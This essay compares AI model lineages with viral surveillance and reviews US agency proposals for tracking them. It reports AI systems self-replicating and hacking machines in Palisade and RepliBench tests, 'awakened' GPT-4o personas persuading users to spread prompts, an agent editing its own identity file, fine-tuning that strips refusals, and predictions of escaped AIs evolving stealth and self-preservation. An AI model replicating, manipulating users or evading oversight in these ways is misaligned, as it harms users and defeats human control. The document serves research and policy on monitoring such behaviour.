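# Government agencies for tracking and responding to new AI model families, on the model of public-health surveillance

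## AI model families and how disease surveillance works

A proposed agency for tracking AI models would be a public body, national or international, that watches for new models, sorts them into families, traces their origins and intervenes when one causes harm. Health agencies already do this for viruses. When a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, turns up in a traveller's nasal swab, a laboratory reads its genome and places it on a family tree of earlier variants. Statisticians then estimate how fast it is spreading, and regulators use those estimates when choosing the next vaccine.

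AI models also come in large families. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public library of AI models, counted more than 2 million models there in 2025 and reported that users increasingly build new models from existing ones. The biggest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 descendants of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted only models on its own site, which may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much without an agreed rule for what counts as a descendant.

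### How one model gives rise to another

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, set how strongly each unit of a neural network influences the next. Training gradually adjusts billions of them until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the file for download. A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch, and a derivative is one made from another model. A base model, its derivatives and the links of descent between them form a lineage. A variant is any member of a lineage that differs from its parent in weights or behaviour.

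The simplest way to make a derivative is fine-tuning. The developer loads the parent's weights and continues training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or conversations in Thai. If θ_A is the list of parent A's weights, the child B has weights θ_B = θ_A + Δ, where Δ is the change from the extra training. Δ tends to be small relative to θ_A, so the child keeps most of its parent's knowledge and many of its behaviors, except where the new examples change them. If the first developer trained the parent to refuse dangerous questions, a short round of fine-tuning can undo that.

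Compression makes a model's file smaller and the model cheaper to run. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. In a common 8-bit scheme, the developer finds the largest weight in a block, divides the range on either side of zero into 127 equal steps and rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.125. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight, to about 7. The compressed child differs from its parent only by rounding error and behaves much like it, though performance falls further as fewer bits are used. Rounding of this kind does not hide descent. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which presents a method for telling parent from child, compressed every model in three families to 8 bits and still correctly identified the parent in all 37 parent-child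 pairs when it used every available reference model.

In model merging, the child has two or more parents. The developer combines their weights number by number, so that θ_D = αθ_B + (1 − α)θ_E, where α is often one half. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that every mainstream merging method is linear or nearly linear within each block of weights. The child is therefore a blend of its parents, and if B came from A, D also contains a diluted share of A's weights. The parents need the same architecture, and they are usually close relatives because averaging networks with separate training histories tends to give a poor model. Viruses can also have two parent lineages. The SARS-CoV-2 lineage XFG arose when LF.7 and LP.8.1.2 recombined, according to Public Health Ontario's *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario* (2026).

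In distillation, a developer sends a parent model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The child learns the parent's behaviour without receiving its weights. It learns mainly from the sort of prompts the developer chose, so it may pick up the parent's way of doing mathematics and little else. Because the developer needs only the answers, a model can have children even if the company that owns it keeps its weights secret.

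Developers combine these routes. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes additions to the open Apertus family, including models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights, in formats as small as 3 bits per weight. The invented family below has one example of each route.

| Model | How it came about | Parent | What it takes from the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training from scratch | None | Nothing |
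| B | Fine-tuning of A | A | All of A's weights, slightly shifted |
| C | Compression of B | B | All of B's weights, rounded |
| D | Merging of B and E | B and E | A blend of both sets of weights |
| E | Training from scratch, unrelated to A | None | Nothing |
| F | Distillation from A, starting from random weights | A | A's answers, none of its weights |

Whether F belongs to A's lineage depends on the definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, told its annotators to call a model derived only if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights. B, C and D meet that definition, but F doesn't. The rule is clear and can be applied from a model's documentation, but it is too narrow for an agency concerned with dangerous behaviour, because F may have learned from A what made A dangerous. For surveillance, it makes more sense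 to count F as a derivative.

Real lineages are messier than this one. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) mapped 143 models that go back to a single base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The model with the most connections was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, itself a derivative, so an agency that watched only base models would have missed it. The study also had to group base models with models whose lineage information was incomplete or missing. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered 1.86 million models and found that members of a family resemble one another. However, it measured that resemblance from metadata and from the descriptions that developers upload, which are weak evidence of how the models behave. The metadata are also incomplete. The field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of models on the site document no parent.

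### The surveillance loop

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches that public-health surveillance is the continuous, systematic collection, analysis and interpretation of health data, closely tied to getting the results quickly to the people responsible for prevention and control. It has little to do with spying on individuals. *Lesson 5* of a CDC training course adds that the results should go back to those who supplied the data. In practice the work is a cycle of case definition, reporting, laboratory confirmation, analysis, public warning and action, after which the agency keeps watching to see whether the action worked.

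A case definition is the set of written criteria that decide what counts as a case. For COVID-19, CDC uses three grades. A case is confirmed if a certified laboratory has found viral RNA with a molecular test or by sequencing. It is probable if the evidence is an antigen test from a certified provider. A suspect case has weaker support, such as a test outside the certification scheme or a death certificate alone, and is not counted. A second positive test in the same person counts as a new case if more than 90 days have passed or if sequencing shows a different lineage. These criteria are meant to make a case in Ohio comparable to a case in Texas, not to guide treatment. Changing them makes counts harder to compare. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* (Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) names the repeated changes of definition early in the pandemic as a key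 difficulty with the first data.

Each US state keeps a list of notifiable diseases, which doctors and laboratories must report by law. Jay Varma, who led infectious disease programmes at New York City's health department, describes the steps in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful*: a patient with symptoms sees a doctor, the doctor sends a specimen to a laboratory, and the laboratory sends its result to a health agency. Many reports still come by fax or phone. Staff remove duplicates by hand and phone people for missing details, and a department may not notice that a laboratory has stopped reporting until it reviews past trends.

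A positive test shows that the virus is present but not which variant it is. To find out, public health laboratories send a share of their specimens to CDC, which extracts the RNA, sequences it, checks the quality and posts the result in a public database. CDC says it takes ten days or more to get from receiving a specimen to having a finished sequence. It then picks a few representative viruses, grows them and tests them against antibodies and drugs. CDC's *What is Genomic Surveillance?* explains that sequencing a sample of cases is enough if the sample represents the population. National surveillance of variants began in November 2020. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of reported positive cases sequenced rose from 0.1% in the two weeks to 2 January 2021 to 3.1% in the two weeks to 24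 April.

CDC's *Variants and Genomic Surveillance* describes how the agency uses sequences to estimate how common each variant is. CDC groups viruses by descent. It folds any lineage below 1% into its parent, and may list a lineage above 1% separately if mutations in the spike protein could affect vaccines, spread or severity. It leaves out sequences from outbreak investigations and airports because they would skew the national estimates. For the latest weeks, where sequences are still missing, it publishes a "nowcast", a projection from a statistical model.

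The delay matters a great deal when a variant spreads fast. Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, found that Delta went from 1% to over half of US viruses in eight weeks in 2021, and that Omicron did so in two. Omicron's share at first doubled every 3.2 days, while the median wait between taking a sample and having its sequence was 15 days. A variant that kept doubling at that rate would grow about 26-fold during the wait. Lipsitch and colleagues note that US agencies also rarely linked their sequences to patient outcomes, so they could often say which variant was spreading but not how much harm it did.

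The variant BA.3.2 shows how the surveillance loop worked after the emergency ended. Shakya, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*, trace it to a swab from a five-year-old boy in South Africa in November 2024. Its spike protein had roughly 70 to 75 changes relative to the strains in the current vaccines, enough to distinguish it immediately. CDC first found it in the United States on 27 June 2025, in a volunteer who had flown to San Francisco from the Netherlands. Wastewater from Rhode Island tested positive in November, but the first American patient was not recorded until January 2026. By 11 February, surveillance had found the variant in 132 wastewater samples from 25 states and only five patients. In most states, it appeared in wastewater many weeks before it appeared in any patient.

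BA.3.2 was found in five patients among 2,579 sequenced viruses, or 0.19%, with a confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.45%. Those sequences amount to roughly 250 a week, compared with a national average of more than 35,000 a week in the second half of 2021. Shakya and colleagues say that the decline has made surveillance less sensitive and slowed the identification of new variants. Despite the limited data, CDC published the findings in March, warning that BA.3.2 evades antibodies well in the laboratory but cautioning that it had not rapidly displaced other variants anywhere.

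In May, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to choose the strain for the 2026–27 vaccine. Axios' *FDA vaccine advisers recommend updating COVID shots* (2026) reported that XFG made up more than half of US cases by then, and that there was concern about a shortage of surveillance data. According to FDA slides, vaccines based on a branch of BA.3.2 improved protection against that branch but might give weaker responses to XFG and its relatives. The advisers recommended XFG, and the agency told manufacturers to use it, according to FDA's *COVID-19 Vaccines (2026-2027 Formula) for Use in the United States* (2026).

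### Model files, agents and personas

The CDC can write a case definition for COVID-19 because it knows it is counting infections in people. An AI agency could choose from at least three things to count, and the counts could easily differ.

One is the model file, a fixed object that does nothing until somebody runs it. Anyone can compute a hash from the file, a short fingerprint that is the same for every exact copy and changes if a single weight changes. This makes exact copies easy to match, but it also makes a file easy to disguise. C behaves almost exactly like B but has a completely different hash.

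A running agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that executes code, to act over many steps. One copy of C can run a thousand agents at once, each with its own instructions, memory and permissions. The operator can also replace C with E without changing an agent's instructions, memory or accounts, and it may still look like the same agent to the people it emails.

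A persona is a pattern of behaviour, including tone, aims and ways of handling users, that can move between models. An operator can copy it by giving a different model the same written instructions, or by fine-tuning that model on transcripts of the first. B and E could therefore have the same persona even though they share no ancestor. An agency would have to test case by case how much of a persona survives such a move.

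Suppose that 300 agents running on C send out fraudulent invoices, and 50 more running on F do the same from the same pasted instructions. This is one incident with two models if the agency counts files, 350 cases if it counts agents, and one case if it counts personas. The remedies also differ. Removing C from a download site doesn't stop the agents already running, and shutting down all 350 agents leaves the files in place. Neither step removes the instructions, which might be short enough to fit in a text message. CDC's rule for repeat infections, which counts a different lineage as a new case, would also cause trouble. An operator who switched from C to E during the fraud would start a second case, even though the victims would notice no change.

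## How far AI models resemble pathogens and malware

An agency that tracks a virus can assume that the virus replicates without anyone intending it to, and that each copy closely resembles the one before. If AI models behave the same way, an agency can use the methods of disease surveillance with few changes. But if people make and spread every copy on purpose, models are more like ordinary software, and the agency should mostly monitor those people.

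### The argument that models evolve

In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel argues that natural selection is already shaping AI. The essay relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, which do not require genes or living cells. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heritability) and some variants reproduce faster than others (selection).

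Published models seem to meet all three conditions: variation, inheritance and selection. Qwen's descendants alone show plenty of variation. Derivatives that start from a parent's weights inherit most of its traits. Traits can even pass through data that seem unrelated to them. Turtel cites work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a model that preferred owls passed that preference to another model through training data consisting only of numbers. Selection is visible on Hugging Face, where downloads range from none for the least popular models to millions for the most popular. Developers pick models for their size, speed and scores on standard tests, and only the models they pick have descendants.

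The argument works, but it proves less than it seems to, because dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Puppies differ, they take after their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have litters. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. With published models, a person decides on nearly every copy, so a lineage such as Qwen's looks more like a breed than a wild virus.

Developers also design most of the changes. A virus mutates without regard to what would help it, so a useful mutation becomes common mainly because its carriers leave more copies. A developer who wants a model to speak better Thai trains it on Thai. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two causes:

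Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's score on some trait, w is the number of derivatives it has, and Δz is the average difference between its derivatives' scores and its own. A bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance and E is the mean over all parents. The left side is the change in the average score from parents to derivatives. The first term on the right is the part of that change due to selection, and the second is the part due to changes made in copying.

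Suppose that in the invented family, model B refuses 90% of dangerous requests and model E refuses 50%, an average of 70%, and that developers make one derivative of B and three of E. If the derivatives inherited their parents' refusal rates exactly, they would average 60%, a 10-point fall due to selection. If fine-tuning also takes 20 points off every derivative, the average drops to 40%, and fine-tuning accounts for two-thirds of the total fall. An agency that attributed the whole fall to selection would investigate what made E popular, when fine-tuning was the bigger problem. To separate the two effects in a real lineage, the agency would have to measure the trait in both parents and derivatives, because download counts don't include it.

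A model file also does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer. Turtel replies that viruses can't reproduce without a host either, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. Turtel borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between a replicator, which is whatever gets copied, and a vehicle, which is whatever carries it. A replicator needn't build its own vehicle. For AI, Turtel takes the replicator to be smaller than a whole model, namely the traits and patterns of weights that lead people to copy one. This shows that dependence on humans doesn't rule out evolution. But the dependence still matters a great deal to an agency, because a company chooses every month whether to keep paying for the computers that run a model, while an infected person doesn't choose to make more virus.

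How a model gets copied also affects which traits to expect. Turtel predicts that escaped AIs would evolve stealth, self-preservation and cooperation with similar models. Stealth doesn't help a model that depends on developers to copy it, because nobody downloads a model they haven't noticed. The prediction therefore holds only if models copy themselves. Turtel also finds some comfort in the idea that viruses tend to become less deadly, since a parasite that wipes out its hosts has nowhere to live. This is a weak reason for optimism, because selection acts on how well a parasite spreads, and one that spreads before it does its damage loses very little by being deadly.

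Users can affect which AI models stay in use in ways that no developer planned. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within about 24 hours. It moved to retire the model for good only in February 2026, again over protests. Users' fondness for GPT-4o acted somewhat like a selection pressure, helping to keep the model running for about six months after OpenAI first tried to withdraw it, though OpenAI made the final decision.

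### Personas as the thing that spreads

The best evidence that personas replicate, rather than models, also comes from GPT-4o. In 2025, some of its users encountered personas that claimed to have "awakened". Adele Lopez documented them in an essay on parasitic AI and found that they persuaded people to run and share particular prompts, which brought out a similar persona for the next user. The personas spread this way while the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

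On the parasite view, the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that reproduces a persona, and the persona is a symptom. The persona can be kind, and even sincere, while the pattern spreads in ways that harm users, so an investigator who judged a persona only by how it treats users would miss the harm.

The way the wave ended counts against the parasite view, at least for 2025, because a parasite that dies out when one company withdraws one product isn't very independent. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how OpenAI trained its models not to support awakened personas, then routed suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched off GPT-4o in the chat interface. The prompts are still in circulation, but pasting them into another model generally doesn't bring back the same persona with much fidelity. The post warns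 that the outcome depended on OpenAI's control of the weights and on other developers not offering the personas a refuge. OpenAI would not have had that control if the weights had been open.

The same post reports a laboratory test of whether a persona could move between models with more help. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o that readily adopted an awakened persona from Reddit. They let the persona, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its assistant, specify 50 conversations, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them. They measured how much more the fresh copy favoured the awakened identity than six alternatives. Without written instructions, its score rose from −1.08 to +1.38. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different family, rose only from +0.25 to +0.42 after the same training.

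The researchers also showed the original persona 50 pairs of replies and asked it to pick its own. When the other reply came from the newly trained model running with the persona's written instructions, the original was right 58% of the time, which is compatible with guessing. The post presents this as a sign of faithful replication, but two of its other results suggest that most of what the original recognised came from the written instructions. The original picked correctly in 49 of 50 trials when the new model ran without the instructions, and it mistook an untrained GPT-4o's reply for its own in 39 of 50 when GPT-4o ran with them. This test gives little sign that the training added much.

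*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, considers agents that could pass on their own instructions without human help. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Everything particular to an OpenClaw agent fits in text files of about 50 kilobytes, which are easy to move. The program is free to download, and the agent reasons using a model it reaches over the internet. By comparison, a fairly small model of 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, roughly a million times as much. The essay points out that these agents would combine the planning ability of AI models, which are hard to copy, with the ease of copying of computer viruses, which can't adapt. The agent would multiply together with its files, and its persona might well change whenever it switched to another model.

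The files can also change without a developer. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent whose identity file changed 14 times in 30 days. The operator made two of the edits and the agent made the other 12, one of which deleted the phrase "eager to please" from its own description. The weights never changed, so an inspector who looked only at them would have missed these edits. This is variation in a single agent. Selection would require many such agents, with some edits leading to more copies than others.

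One reader of eggsyntax's essay, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, said it was passive and seldom acted without asking permission. The frontier models that make such agents effective are expensive to run, so a runaway agent would need a steady income. Another reader said that agents could foresee threats and redesign themselves in advance, which random mutation can't do. If so, they would adapt faster than a virus, and biology would be a poor guide to how they do it. In the discussion, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, leaving aside scams that humans start, partly because only a few companies then sold models good enough for long tasks, and those companies could cut the agents off. That protection weakens as open-weight models improve.

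### Evidence on self-replication

Researchers have worried for several years that models might copy themselves. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, an early report on language-model agents from the Alignment Research Center, argued that tests made of short, self-contained questions reveal little about how a system would behave in the real world. The team behind it later became METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2024, METR published a threat model of how agents that copied themselves and acquired their own computing power might grow into a large population. Researchers have since measured some of the abilities involved.

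The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tracks models' ability to replicate themselves. AISI's RepliBench tests measure whether a model can obtain a model's weights and computing power, start a copy and keep it running. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI considers them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and has no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

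The evaluations test each step separately, often against simulated banks and cloud companies, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can copy itself in 60% of attempts. If an agent had to complete four independent steps and succeeded at each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts, and it would also have to avoid detection throughout. UK AISI explains that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that success on every task wouldn't guarantee that it could. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark of five tasks, scores replication and persistence on separate scales. An agency would want that distinction because a copy that lasts a month is a much bigger problem than one that lasts an hour.

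In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research tested the steps together. *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* reports that agents broke into other machines on a test network and set up working copies of a model on them, and that a copy could then do the same to another machine. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of two open-weight Qwen models, the one with 27 billion weights succeeded in 33% and the one with 122 billion in 6 to 19%. Model size would therefore be a poor way for an agency to decide which models to watch.

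The 81% measures ability, not inclination, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen instead. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the target machines were vulnerable by design, and the experts it consulted were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. O'Reilly, a security expert, told Futurism in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades but that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a language model running on the captured machine.

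Palisade also published a simulator that extends its measured success rates to the open internet. In it, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from a single agent, that is a doubling about every 53 minutes, compared with 3.2 days for Omicron. But the simulator wrongly assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Each new copy needs a machine that is both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a language model. Even the smaller Qwen model ran on an A100, a specialised data-centre chip that most web servers don't have. Growth would slow as suitable machines ran out, so an estimate that ignores their number can't be used to forecast an outbreak. The study is better evidence for a narrower point, reported in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed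 elsewhere.

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagined that the release of a capable open model in mid-2026 would start a wave of AIs replicating outside human control, with about 100,000 of them by November. As of early October 2026, no such population has been found, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July started out inside OpenAI's own evaluation. Some rogue agents could be hiding, but 100,000 would be hard to overlook, especially since most of them earn money in the scenario, often illegally.

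### What malware adds to the comparison

The Palisade agents behaved more like malware, which is software written to do harm, than like viruses in a body. Malware has an author, often a recognisable signature, and sometimes a patch that stops it, but AI models differ from it in all three respects.

Investigators can't safely assume that a model's developer meant harm or that nobody wants the model on their computer, as they can with malware. In the invented family, the developer of C may have wanted only a smaller file. In the invoice fraud, the culprit was the operator who wrote the instructions, and someone else might be using the same file to write honest invoices. An agency would need to identify both the developer and the operator, and identifying the operator will often be more useful.

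Antivirus programs recognise known malware by a signature, which may be a hash of the file or a distinctive stretch of code. A hash is easy to defeat for models, as C showed. Malware authors disguise their code too, and defenders have responded by watching what a program does when it runs. This method only partly works for models, because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, whereas ransomware encrypts files wherever it lands. An agency could test a model a thousand times without using the instructions that make it dangerous. An analyst also can't simply look for the harmful part in the weights, because they aren't readable in the way that a program's code is.

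Patching software, as is done against malware, also works well against AI models that break into computers. If an intruder enters through a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can fix the flaw, and everyone who installs the fix closes that route, whether the intruder is a criminal, a computer worm or an agent running on Opus. But the model itself can't always be patched. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. UK AISI points out that this is impossible with open weights, because the defender no longer hosts them. Later fixes won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

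Malware also shows that a successful response may not last. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the Emotet malware's servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. A reader of the essay used the example of antibiotics to warn against measures that kill most self-replicating agents but leave the hardiest to multiply and replace them. That warning applies to agents that change as they copy themselves. Something similar could happen with published models through human choice, as users whose favourite model is gone switch to one that is still available.

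### What an agency can borrow from epidemiology

An agency could use the methods of disease surveillance even if models didn't evolve at all. Jeong makes a similar argument about medicine as a whole. A doctor can't see a patient's liver and an engineer can't see why a model gives a false answer, so both have to rely on outward signs, tests and follow-up. Jeong doesn't claim that models are alive, and so denies that the comparison is anthropomorphic. The argument is about diagnosing single models, but it extends to populations. Written case definitions, representative samples and laboratory confirmation are ways of counting carefully, so they would be as useful for AI models or road accidents as they are for disease.

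The biology carries over much less well. Biologists can estimate when two viral lineages separated by counting the differences between their genomes, because a virus's genome changes at a fairly steady rate. A developer can alter every weight in a model in one afternoon and then leave it alone for a year. Short projections of a virus's growth are possible because its properties and people's immunity tend to change gradually, whereas a model can go from no users to millions overnight because a company changed a default setting. Viral RNA in a nasal swab is also good evidence of an infection, but a model file on a download site may never have been run.

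Nobody wants coronaviruses or ransomware, so eliminating them completely is a sensible goal, though often an unrealistic one. Most of Qwen's descendants, by contrast, are probably ordinary tools, and an agency that tried to eliminate the whole lineage because of a few dangerous members would take the rest away from the people who use them.

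## Proposals for a government agency

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a plan for a public agency that would track AI model lineages as the CDC tracks those of SARS-CoV-2. Several proposals cover parts of such a plan. Almost all are American, and they concentrate on a few large developers rather than on the many thousands of people who make derivative models.

The work that borrows most openly from public health proposes methods rather than institutions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares AI systems to pathogens because exposure to either is hard to measure and reports of harm are patchy. It uses epidemiological reasoning to interpret incident counts. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes standard fields for recording the inputs and outputs of deployed models, so that auditors can compare risks across models. *To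 defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of defensive AI programs that would watch power grids, DNA orders and the like for signs of attack.

Other proposals would create registers of models or records of incidents. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues for a government register of advanced models and considers which models should qualify and what information the register should hold. An agency could use this as its catalogue of known models, though it would still have to find the unregistered ones. Castro's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (2024) proposed that Congress have the new US AI Safety Institute track AI failures. The Future Society, a nonprofit, later called for a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). *A proposal for an incident regime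 that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. But an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and it may not identify the model involved, let alone its parent model.

Five proposals come closer to describing a working system. They differ mainly in whether they rely on developers' own tests, secret intelligence or a government laboratory.

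### Early warning from the largest developers

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gives the most detailed design. It covers dual-use capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but might also help defenders. Finding flaws in software is one example. Anyone who discovered such a capability, whether a developer's employee, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinating office. The office would sort the reports and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies that could act on them. Each type of threat would have a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would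 take over the response.

Kraprayoon and colleagues would put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that administers export controls. It would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. Developers would have to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A report would identify the developer and the model, and describe the safety tests, their results, the computing power used and the planned safeguards. The office couldn't order a company to change or withdraw anything.

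BIS was a natural choice in 2024 because it already received such reports under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In case the order was revoked, the memo proposed voluntary reporting under agreements that limit how agencies may use the information.

The compute threshold would exclude almost all derivatives. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Fine-tuning a model of 27 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly six million times fewer than the threshold. Even training that model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens takes about 4.9 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the threshold. Yet one of the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests was that size. Kraprayoon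 and colleagues say that the government might need to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, for example if outside developers found ways to bring out dangerous behaviour in released models. The 27-billion-weight model trained from scratch would still fall below it. The agency could instead add the parent's training operations to the child's total, but then every hobbyist who fine-tuned a very large open model would have to file a report.

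The memo also excludes fine-tuning techniques from the reports, since rivals could steal them. This is reasonable, but the agency could still ask for the name of a model's parent, which reveals much less.

### Sharing threat intelligence

VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes an earlier proposal for an "AI observatory", a US government centre that would evaluate AI threats and share information about them. The idea became more urgent with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for 18 days in June 2026.

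*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to combine evidence that is split between companies and intelligence agencies. A company might notice a customer asking odd questions about growing a pathogen without being able to know that they match the work of a foreign weapons programme. An intelligence agency might know about the programme but never see the questions. The centre's staff would have security clearances and could look at both. Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. In return, the centre would send them threat assessments and test their models using classified information.

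Hersman would start with biological threats, because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks already exist. Participation would apparently be voluntary, with relief from legal liability as an incentive. Companies and the government would govern the centre together, but Hersman doesn't settle which department would house it.

*After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would give a similar job to an existing office. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would be the "federal fusion point" for AI risk. It would combine its classified intelligence with what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) learns from companies and outside testers. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has most of the government's expertise in testing advanced models.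 CAISI would also negotiate access to models that companies use internally and may never release.

Rosen and Covino link information to action more closely than Hersman does. ODNI would list warning signs and tie them to responses, such as stronger export controls. If an incident passed a set level of severity, a council called REACT would bring in outside experts whom the government had already vetted.

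Rosen and Covino also propose an identifier for each AI agent that a federal agency uses, so that the agency could log what the agent does and revoke its permissions. Because operators can swap an agent's model, the log would have to record which one was running at each moment. Otherwise, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent misbehaved on model C or on model E. The identifiers wouldn't help with the invoice fraud described earlier, because they are only for the government's own agents. For hostile agents, Rosen and Covino suggest an exchange through which model and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt them.

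### Testing through CAISI

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, would build the system around CAISI. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making CAISI the lead office for AI risks across the government and giving it adequate funding. Companies would continue to share information voluntarily, while the White House's science office prepared a plan to require sharing if the voluntary approach stopped working. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become inadequate as transparency gets more costly for companies. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which would give the government a source of information that the companies don't control.

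The CNAS proposal focuses more than the others on what happens during and after an emergency. Officials would write emergency plans and rehearse them with companies and nonprofits. They would also review each incident afterwards for lessons, which is the closest any of the five proposals comes to CDC's practice of checking whether an intervention worked.

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, published by Lawfare, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) also favour CAISI, starting with voluntary reviews of models before release. Their article covers open weights in the most detail. A reviewer who clears a hosted model relies partly on its safeguards, such as its refusal to answer dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI to develop tests that assume the safeguards will fail.

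One way to run such a test is to fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and then measure what it can do. In the invented family, CAISI would test A this way before it has any children, to estimate how its most dangerous child might behave. This would catch many dangerous derivatives early, but it can't reveal abilities that a later developer adds by training the model further or merging it with one that CAISI has never seen.

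### Gaps in the surveillance loop

The table compares the five proposals with the steps of disease surveillance.

| Step | Kraprayoon and colleagues | Hersman | Rosen and Covino | CNAS | Leicht and Phillips-Robins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Compute threshold; other standards to follow | None yet | Warning signs and severity levels, still to be written | None in its main recommendations | Standards for open models, still to be written |
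| Reporting | Mandatory above the threshold | Voluntary, in both directions | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, with a mandate in reserve | Voluntary reviews |
| Confirmation by testing | Working groups check reports | Classified tests | CAISI, including internal models | CAISI | CAISI, including open models |
| Analysis | Sorting of reports | Combined with intelligence | Combined with intelligence | CAISI and a working group | Little detail |
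| Public warning | No | No | No | Reports to Congress | No |
| Action | Countermeasures by lead agencies | Warnings to other bodies | Set responses and REACT | Emergency plans and exercises | Defences built in advance |
| Follow-up | No | No | Monitoring standards | Review after incidents | No |
| Tracking of derivatives | No | No | No | No | No, but tests allow for modification |

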